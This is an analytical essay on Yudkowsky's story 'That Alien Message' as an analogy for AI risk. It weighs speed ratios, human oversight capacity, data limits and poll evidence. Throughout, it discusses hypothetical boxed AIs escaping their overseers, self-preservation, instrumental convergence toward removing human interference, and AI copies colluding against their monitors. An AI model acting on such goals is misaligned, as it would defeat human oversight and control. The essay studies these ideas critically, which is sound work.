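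Yudkowsky's escape plot has the same weakness. The aliens must grant Internet access, their network must have security holes, the laboratories must fill the orders, somebody must mix the vials, and the tiny machines must work. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would happen about a third of the time. He could fairly answer that a clever mind would have other plans, but the story shows only one.

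He also complains that people start in the wrong place. Asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, singles out one very specific possibility from an enormous number. He compares this to raising a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. By the arithmetic he later applied to the flickering stars, 98 bits would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to four, and two more would identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to narrow the possibilities to those last few, and a film's plot provides none of it.

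Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much smarter, somebody mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

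"That Alien Message" partly meets this standard. Yudkowsky interrupts the story to argue in his own voice for his claim about evidence, and readers can assess that argument without believing in the aliens. He makes no such argument about speed, so readers can judge that claim only by the plot and what they know from elsewhere.

Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of reasoning from fiction was that it stops people from using their own imaginations. The first half of "That Alien Message" probably does the reverse, because it gives readers a puzzle to work on. The second half is more like the films he complained about, because it presents a finished plan. Readers who remember that plan may start asking whether an AI would really send vials through the post.

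### Removing a bad reason for disbelief

The same dispute came up in the comments on *That Alien Message*. One reader warned jvz against taking beliefs from fiction. This reader thought the story usefully illustrated that we shouldn't assume machine intelligence will develop on a human scale, but thought its "enormous relative time differential" was no evidence for the opposite extreme.

A third commenter replied that such fiction is mainly valuable for countering the habit of treating "incredulity as evidence". People often conclude that something can't be true because they can't easily think of how it could be. The reader who had given the warning agreed that the story could "inoculate" people against this if they assumed that a machine must think at a human pace.

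This makes the story useful in a limited way. Suppose somebody thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that a boxed AI could outwit its overseers, solely because they can't imagine how it would. Once Yudkowsky shows them one way it might happen, they lose that reason and should raise their estimate. But the story doesn't help them choose between 5 percent and 50. That depends on how fast real machines think, what goals they have and how well people watch them. Somebody whose doubts were about those things can leave their estimate unchanged after reading the story.

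A LessWrong user took a stricter view in 2015. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* accused the site of preferring thought experiments to real ones, and the user wrote in the comments, "Do NOT update on thought experiments, as thought experiments are not evidence." The user allowed that thought experiments could serve as intuition pumps and help people notice their confusion. Einstein had used them this way for special relativity, but it was real experiments that proved him right.

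Another commenter objected that "elevating hypotheses for consideration is updating," because you must already think an idea more likely than you did before if you choose to test it out of countless others. The user replied that this only corrects old beliefs, by exposing an inconsistency or evidence you hadn't fully taken into account.

Norton and Gendler disagreed less than they thought. Both can accept something close to the view that if a thought experiment makes you notice evidence you had neglected, you should change your estimate because of that evidence. For Yudkowsky's readers, the neglected evidence would be ordinary knowledge about what people can do with plenty of time.

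### How speed affects whether people see a mind

Philosophers can suggest how a story might affect readers, but testing this takes experiments. One set bears directly on speed. Dennett suggested in 1996 that people see minds most readily in things that move at about a human pace. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) tested this in four studies.

| What people judged | Number of people | Size of the effect |
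|---|---|---|
| 22 familiar things, including animals, plants and rocks | 240 | correlations from −0.44 to −0.63 |
| Films of robots, toys and moving shapes, slowed down or sped up | 63 | 0.15 |
| Films of people walking down a street at three speeds | 49 | 0.26 |
| A cartoon blob, with the people around it slowed down or sped up | 94 | 0.04 |

In the first study, people marked on a line how fast each thing moved and how much it seemed to have a mind. The further its speed was from a human's, the less mind they attributed to it, so sloths and houseflies both got lower ratings. An animal's brain size didn't predict the ratings.

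The other three effect sizes are values of eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with speed after accounting for other differences. The walkers moved at about 0.7, 1.4 and 2 metres per second, at least for the first person each participant watched. Participants rated walkers at the middle speed as the most intelligent and competent, and the slowest walkers as the least.

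The most interesting study for readers of Yudkowsky used a cartoon in which a purple blob oozes down a street and eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved at the same speed in every version, but the people in the background moved at the blob's speed, at about a third of it, or at more than three times it. Viewers saw more mind in the blob when its speed matched the people's. This suggests that they judged its speed relative to the people on screen. The effect was small, though, and at the edge of statistical significance.

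Morewedge and colleagues suggest a practical explanation. Guessing something's intentions is useful if you might catch or avoid it. It helps little with a much faster creature, because you can't act on the answer in time, or with a much slower one, because you can easily get out of its way.

If people judge minds in machines the same way, a very fast AI would have an advantage, because its overseers would be inclined to see it as a mechanism rather than a mind. Hutter expected much the same of people watching his sped-up virtual world. Someone who hears that an AI runs a million times faster than a human may also have trouble seeing a mind in it. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by putting the reader on the fast side. The aliens hardly move, while his humans argue, teach students and grow old at a familiar pace, so the reader easily recognizes that the humans have minds.

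The experiments also predict that, as a side effect, readers will find the aliens less intelligent simply because they are slow, as Yudkowsky's humans seem to. Critch's slow-motion video should similarly make the people on the platform seem less intelligent to viewers.

These predictions stretch the results far. The films ran from about fourteen times slower than normal to eight times faster, far below the story's factor of 61 billion. The participants also watched things move, while Yudkowsky's readers only read about it. The cause of the effect is uncertain too. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (*Timescale Halo*, 2014) found that people may simply have a better opinion of anyone who moves at an average speed, without seeing more mind in them. At least one attempt to reproduce the original effect failed when it used walkers within the normal range of human speed. A general dislike of slow people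 would still make Yudkowsky's aliens look bad, but it wouldn't show that overseers would fail to recognize a fast mind.

### What happened when people read arguments about AI

The closest thing to a test of plain arguments is a poll of about 570 Americans by Katja Grace and Nathan Young. Grace, who called it "small and scrappy", described it in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read and rated one of eleven arguments, then estimated the chance again.

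In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percent, from a starting average of 24 percent. The three arguments that raised estimates the most were about speed, dangerous tools, and humans having bad goals of their own. Arguments about AI as a powerful new kind of agent ranked lower.

In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (x-risk means existential risk), Grace and her co-authors argue that people could lose control of what happens, because AI may make events move very fast and people need time to make sensible choices. They compare this to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. A shorter AI Impacts version uses the video game *Tetris*, in which the blocks fall faster and faster until the player loses.

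Both comparisons take one sentence and keep the reader on the slow side, as the driver or the player. Neither requires the AI to have a mind, let alone a secret plan. If speed really does better than most arguments when told this way, people can be made to worry about it without Yudkowsky's exchange of roles. But the ranking may be luck, because eleven arguments and 500 people leave about 45 people for each. At the overall rates, nine of them would move up and seven would move down, and chance alone could easily change that difference by four.

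Grace and Young included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. So people who call an argument convincing may not have changed their minds. The same caution applies to praise for a story, including from the readers who told Yudkowsky that they had never seen anything so persuasive.

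In the first round, the pollsters also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose changes Grace reports, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. In "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky brings up only one objection, about limited data, and answers it. If his readers are like the people in the poll, some of the story's force may come from leaving out other objections, and a fair list of them at the end could take that force away.

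Neither the polls nor the experiments on speed used Yudkowsky's story or any other story about AI. A researcher could give one group of readers the story and another the six-step argument, with the same facts and objections in both. The researcher could then ask what a boxed mind might do while it waited a thousand years for its overseers to finish a sentence, and count each group's answers that weren't in the text. This would be more useful than only asking how worried the readers were, which wouldn't be enough to separate Gendler's view from Norton's.

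## Where does the comparison with AI mislead?

Yudkowsky chose the speed ratio in "That Alien Message", 61 billion to one, to suit his plot, and in 2008 nobody had a thinking machine to compare it with. People can now time AI models at work. The models are faster than people at many tasks, but by far less than a factor of 61 billion.

### How fast AI works now

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text one token at a time, and a token is on average about three quarters of an English word. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes 78.1 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. That is about 3,500 words per minute. The human rates below are rough averages for adults.

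| What a person does | Words per minute | How many times faster the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 40 | 88 |
| Speaking | 150 | 23 |
| Reading silently | 240 | 15 |

These ratios compare how fast humans and models write, rather than how fast they think. Someone who writes a thousand good words in a day types for perhaps half an hour and spends the rest of the time deciding what to say. Before models answer a hard question, they also write out long chains of reasoning that the user may never see, so a model that writes quickly can still be slow to answer.

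Time per finished task is a fairer measure. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists this for more than 250 models. On 23 November 2026, the ten entries with the highest intelligence scores took between 10 and 41.5 minutes per task, with an average of about 23. The leaderboard doesn't time people, but 23 minutes would be about 21 times as fast as a skilled person who needed eight hours for one of these tasks, and less than three times as fast as one who needed an hour.

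The same ten entries took between 36 seconds and more than five and a half minutes to begin an answer. In the story, the humans wait thousands of years for an alien to finish a gesture, whereas a person who asks one of these models a question has to wait for the model.

The fastest models also aren't the most intelligent. Artificial Analysis has listed K2 Horizon 375B A23B as one of the two fastest at producing text. It takes 3.9 minutes per task, but its intelligence score is 18, while the top score is 65. Developers offer many models at several settings, from "low" to "max", and some of the shortest times per task come from low settings. At higher settings, a model spends longer reasoning to give a better answer. Some of the speed that could make AI look faster is therefore used to make it more capable.

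### Why a fast chip doesn't mean a fast mind

Critch's ten-million-fold gap is between transistors and brain cells, and a model needs a huge number of transistor steps to produce even one token.

DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Each parameter used requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 100 billion operations. The chips do many of these at once, but the model's layers must run in order because each needs the result of the one before. The chips also have to fetch the parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. On a chip that runs at two billion cycles per second, about 26 million cycles pass between one token and the next.

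Engineers can recover some of this lost speed. DeepSeek offers an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast system predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them all at once. Correct predictions let one parallel step replace several serial ones. A model can also write a program and run it at the chip's full speed, as a human programmer can. The measured rates will probably rise, but nobody can calculate how far from a chip's clock speed.

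The usual reply is that the danger doesn't depend on such an enormous speedup. A commenter on Critch's post about the slow-motion video doubted the factor of ten million but found a factor of a hundred plausible, given enough energy, and thought the argument still mostly worked.

If the overseers go home at six in the evening and come back at ten the next morning, an AI running at a ratio of 100 has had 1,600 hours, or forty working weeks for a person. Even at today's speeds, people can't keep up by reading. In those sixteen hours, DeepSeek's model would write about 3.4 million words at its usual rate, and one person would need almost six working weeks to read them. If a thousand copies were running, the overseers would need a thousand people reading for that long, or another AI to do the reading.

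At a speed ratio of 100, though, real overseers can interrupt, ask for a shorter explanation, or stop the machine overnight, so how careful they are matters a great deal. Yudkowsky's aliens couldn't have done any of this in time, however careful they were.

### Waiting for the world

A fast mind still has to wait for slow physical experiments. One commenter on *That Alien Message* asked whether existing experiments would be enough for an AI, however much it learned from them. Some effects might be too subtle for any existing instrument to detect. To find out whether protons decay, for example, an AI might need better equipment and time to build and run it. Another commenter pointed out that learning from a falling rock requires comparing it with a rock that nobody dropped. An AI watching through a webcam depends on the webcam's owner to show it both.

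Physical work is also hard to speed up. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a laboratory robot that moved its arm a hundred times faster would have to put 10,000 times as much energy into each movement. A fast AI would still have to wait for cells to divide and for committees to make decisions.

Imagine a twelve-month research project with nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for cells to grow. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, the waiting soon takes up nearly all the time:

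| Speed ratio | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 27 days | 3 months | just under 4 months |
| 100 | less than 3 days | 3 months | a little over 3 months |
| 61 billion | less than a thousandth of a second | 3 months | 3 months |

Raising the speed ratio from 100 to the story's figure saves less than three days. This makes the story's figure look even less relevant, but it also supports the reply that a modest ratio is enough, because a mind that thinks a hundred times faster than a person already gets almost all the benefit that speed can bring to a project like this.

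Some work doesn't require this kind of waiting. A mathematician can prove a theorem without building an instrument or growing anything in a dish, so an AI working on a proof could use nearly all of its speed.

People don't always have to match an AI's speed to check its work. If the AI writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a computer can check every step. A person who read one line every five seconds would need almost seven working years to get through a proof of ten million lines, but a computer could check it far sooner. Mathematics is unusual, though, because a proof can be checked without being understood.

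Biology has nothing like this. An AI can search DNA databases for new enzymes, and the search can show that a gene exists and resembles other genes. But to learn what an enzyme does, somebody usually has to make it and test it.

Such a search may also finish quickly more because many copies of a model run at once than because each copy is fast. If a thousand copies searched for twenty hours, they would do 20,000 hours of work, which would take one copy more than two years at the same pace without a break. The copies can divide the work because each can search part of a database without waiting for the others.

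Slow people hold a fast AI back, but this protects them only as long as they are willing to put up with the delay. If waiting for human approval takes up most of a project, an organization that skips the approval finishes first. One commenter in the debate over Critch's argument observed that AI systems that can work around people, and people who delegate more decisions to AI, will have an advantage over those that don't.

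### What the boxed mind has to work with

In a September 2024 comment on the film version of *That Alien Message*, the forum user titotal called it "a really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk". The humans in the story have a whole universe to compute with. They can build any machine their physics allows and run experiments on real matter. An AI has only the computers that people give it, and titotal expects humanity as a whole to have far more computing power than any AI until the AI has already taken over part of the world. That takeover is a large part of what would be difficult for the AI, so titotal thinks it's misleading to imagine the AI having thousands of years to run experiments.

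The humans in the story get their thousand years for free and without anyone noticing, but somebody would have to provide the machines for an AI and pay for them. The top-scoring entry on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard cost $26.54 per task and took 41.5 minutes, or about $38 an hour and $336,000 for a year of continuous work. If it works twenty times as fast as a person, a thousand years of human work would take it fifty years and cost about $17 million. A large company could easily afford that, and fifty copies could finish in a year if they could divide up the work.

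A reader of the original story raised a different problem with its computing power. The humans infer that the aliens' physics allows much more powerful computers than human physics does. The reader doubted that the humans could work out how the aliens' proteins fold, because a weaker computer might never manage to simulate the process. Someone replied that the proteins needn't use all the power their physics allows. The problem doesn't apply to real AI, which exists in the same universe as its makers.

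Yudkowsky's aliens also seem to have no earlier experience of overseeing minds they created, while real AI overseers do. The leaderboard covers more than 250 models, most of them much weaker than the best, and titotal expects any dangerous AI to come after many less intelligent ones and to share the world with independent ones. Some of these might cause smaller-scale harm first, which would warn people. In titotal's version of the story, the aliens' first message is a threat instead of "rock". They announce that the last people they contacted got into their internet and caused deaths, that they are watching everything, and that they will delete the whole universe if anyone tries it again.

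This is a serious gap in the comparison, though a warning helps only if people notice it and act on it, and it may come later than they expect. A commenter on *That Alien Message* argued that there would be plenty of time to prepare. The commenter estimated that computers had about a thousandth of one human's intelligence and supposed that this doubled every year. Computers would then match one human after ten years, a thousand humans after twenty, and all of human civilization after a thousand years. The last figure is badly wrong, even on the commenter's own assumptions. A thousandth of a human has to double only about 43 times to equal seven billion people, which would take about 43 years.

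In a reply to titotal under the film, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the analogy was poor but still found it "a semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AI would threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals and people had no other serious protection. Another user, mako yass, replied that pointing out the differences was useful but didn't make the analogy bad. Mako yass thought people should use stories to improve a general model of how the world works, which they can then apply to situations unlike any of the stories, rather than make decisions by finding the story most like the present and assuming it will repeat.

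Greenblatt's defence applies only to a machine that is already very superhuman. Such a machine has presumably got past the limits titotal describes, so the story can illustrate what it might be like without showing how anyone would build it or what would happen along the way.

### One falling apple

The story's humans learn a universe's physics from a few pictures, and Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence could do much the same with a webcam. In 2023, titotal, who has a PhD in computational physics, wrote an essay on that claim. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of a falling apple would make Newton's theory of gravity look very likely, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity look fairly likely.

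The first few frames reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, as they would on a round object. The AI could infer from this that the picture shows a three-dimensional world. A third frame shows that the apple's speed is changing. After that, each frame adds less, because the AI can already predict most of what it will see. To make this point, titotal asks what the twenty-first frame shows that the first twenty didn't.

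Falling apples can even count against Newton's claim that all masses attract one another, because two apples that fall side by side don't seem to approach each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, each pulls the other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, which is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, that force would move each apple by just over a billionth of a metre. The essay gives about a tenth of this distance, apparently because of a slip in dividing the force by the apple's mass.

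To explain the fall as Newton did, the AI would have to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it. It would be simpler to guess that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Physicists settled such questions with equipment built for the purpose. In 1798, for example, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls with a balance so delicate that he had to shield it from draughts.

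General relativity is harder still to reach this way. Its predictions differ from Newton's by tiny amounts, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. In Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's ideal, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its starting weight. If general relativity needed 100 more bits than Newton's theory, it would start with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times less weight, and no number of frames that both theories predict equally well would change that ratio.

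Yudkowsky's defenders replied that titotal was treating a superintelligence like a clever human with a physics problem. One suggested that the equations of general relativity fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a photograph can hold a few megabytes, which should be far more data than an ideal reasoner needs. Another replied that quantum theory makes something like general relativity the natural theory of gravity, so specifying it may not take extra bits. In response, titotal said that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute.

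Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as its favourite theory. He may be right about that, since mathematicians invent many structures before anyone has a use for them. But a theory that no available evidence favours isn't much use to the mind that thinks of it. The ideal reasoner who could test every possible theory can't exist on a real computer, so its abilities show how much a picture could reveal in principle, not what an AI would learn from it.

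In the essay, titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, and invites them to think about how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. titotal later reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made without any code for Newtonian gravity or relativity. A superintelligence that had confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

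A reader of *That Alien Message* made a more general objection about repetition, arguing that Yudkowsky treated pieces of information as independent when most observations of one scene depend heavily on each other. If each frame contained half as much new information as the one before, even an endless video would contain only twice as much as its first frame. Someone replied, fairly, that the story already allows for this, since the humans learn almost nothing new from the fourth grid onward.

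### Humanity's records

One reader of *That Alien Message* pointed out that the humans don't start from the grids alone, because they bring thousands of years of science to the problem. An AI with only a webcam wouldn't have that. But an AI that could read the internet, even without being able to write to it, would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so the reader thought the comparison roughly held.

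Developers now train large models on trillions of words before anyone uses them. A person reading day and night at 240 words per minute would need almost 8,000 years to read one trillion. The training text contains Newton's laws, Einstein's equations and the measurements that support them, so a model doesn't have to deduce them from a falling apple. Yudkowsky's humans spend millions of years working out their overseers' psychology, whereas a model's training text already contains a great deal about people, in novels, advice columns and arguments from comment sections.

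At the end of the apple essay, titotal grants that no real AI would be nearly as constrained as one with only two frames to study, and doubts that the limits of the two-frame AI would reassure anyone. The main point still applies, because the records available to a real AI contain only what somebody has measured or written down. An AI looking for new enzymes can search decades of other people's DNA sequencing, but if nobody has studied an enzyme, the AI can't learn for certain from any database what that enzyme does.

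Yudkowsky's humans have too little data and too much time to resemble today's AI. A real model is trained on more text than any one person could read, and it works perhaps tens of times faster than a person. Its advantage comes more from that text than from thinking for a very long time about a single picture.

### What people bring to the part

The humans in the story want to live, dislike being confined and work together. Yudkowsky never argues that an AI would have these qualities, and readers don't ask for an argument because they expect people to have them.

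Some readers doubted that even humans would act as they do in the story. One asked why we would kill our creators, and thought most humans would be more likely to worship the beings who ran their simulation. A reply suggested that this depended on the creators, since we might see no value in beings who cared only about making paperclips. The reply also compared our makers to evolution, which shaped us to pass on our genes. People go against that "purpose" all the time, for example by using contraception, and hardly anyone feels guilty about it.

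About four years later, iwdw, who had worked out how long the humans would wait for bodies, returned to the question. Iwdw argued that the humans' long-term survival would depend on the computer they lived in, and that they couldn't count on its owners to move it if, say, an asteroid were coming. They would therefore need control of their own "housing" even if nobody wished them harm.

Another reply in the thread made an argument that didn't rely on human feelings. Power helps with almost any goal, and people who might interfere with an AI limit its power, so an AI with no special concern for people would have a reason to remove that limit. Researchers call this kind of argument instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. It is a better argument about machines than the story's, since it doesn't require an AI to fear death or love freedom. But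 it assumes that the AI has goals for the future. A system that only answers the current question may have nothing to gain from still running tomorrow. Readers who assume an AI shares their love of life may not consider which kind of system they are imagining.

The humans' unity is even less realistic. In half a billion years, nobody warns the aliens, starts a rival plan or tries to make a separate deal with them. About eleven million crews, one after another, keep the secret. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of giving it away, the chance that all of them kept it would be about one in 60,000.

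Copies of one AI model might do better, since they start out identical and don't need to raise and persuade each new generation. But copies with different tasks and information may come to different conclusions, and overseers can have one model check another's work. The aliens have no human working for them. One commenter on the story wanted to build a society of AIs so that no single one could control all the resources. That might help if the AIs had different aims, but not if they all found it useful to cooperate against their overseers.

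### Is it right to keep such minds in a box?

Making the boxed mind human also raises a moral question. RI asked in the comments whether such minds should have to serve their makers' wishes. Yudkowsky thought that would be wrong and wanted an AI that wasn't a person. He also warned of an even worse failure, in which the AI's internal models of people were themselves people.

When another commenter, Julian, asked why a friendly AI shouldn't be a person, Yudkowsky gave several reasons. Making an AI safe is hard enough without also having to give a new kind of person a life worth living. People should be treated as ends in themselves, and he wanted the AI as a means. A very powerful person would have a right to help steer the future, which would leave less of it for everyone else. And a small team of programmers shouldn't make such an irreversible decision for all of humanity.

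Julian at first objected that an AI built to be friendly wouldn't feel that anyone had forced it to be, and that parents often have children partly for their own enjoyment without wronging them. Yudkowsky answered that overseers could correct a mistake in a machine that wasn't a person, or switch it off, but that doing this to a person against their will could be a terrible wrong. Julian then agreed that starting with a non-person would be best, but still wondered what the difference was. Unknown had asked whether Yudkowsky would still want to build a friendly AI if every AI turned out to be conscious.

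The story is a poor picture of the AI Yudkowsky hoped to build. Readers imagine being the boxed mind and so sympathize with it, but he wanted a boxed mind that wasn't a person. The sympathy is warranted only if a real AI is a person, in which case keeping it in a box is a moral problem as well as a practical one.

Sympathy for the humans also affects how readers see the ending. One commenter wrote, "Damn, those aliens got owned," although the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky never says what happens to the aliens once the humans can act at a reasonable speed, and a reader who has been hoping the humans survive can easily finish the story without wondering what happened to the aliens.

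### How alien would an AI be?

The listener who wanted to replace the aliens in Yudkowsky's spoken version with ordinary people also thought he needed to argue for his assumption that an AI and its makers would be strangers. An AI learns human ideas from text that people write, so the listener expected it to turn out more human than we are. The training method might not matter much, since different optimization methods tend to arrive at the same solution.

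That last comparison holds only if the landscape has one main peak, as the listener partly admitted. If it has many, the method and the starting point can decide which one a search finds. Yudkowsky answers that learning to predict people doesn't make something a person, but this also shows only that an AI could be strange inside, not that it is.

A commenter in the discussion of Critch's video had nearly the opposite worry, that talking about speed suggests an AI will see the world as we do, only faster, when it may use quite different concepts. The commenter would have preferred an example that showed this difference, because it explains why teaching a machine what people value could be so hard. "That Alien Message" has both problems. Yudkowsky makes the two sides complete strangers without saying why an AI and its makers would be, and he makes the aliens the strange ones while giving the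 AI an ordinary human mind.
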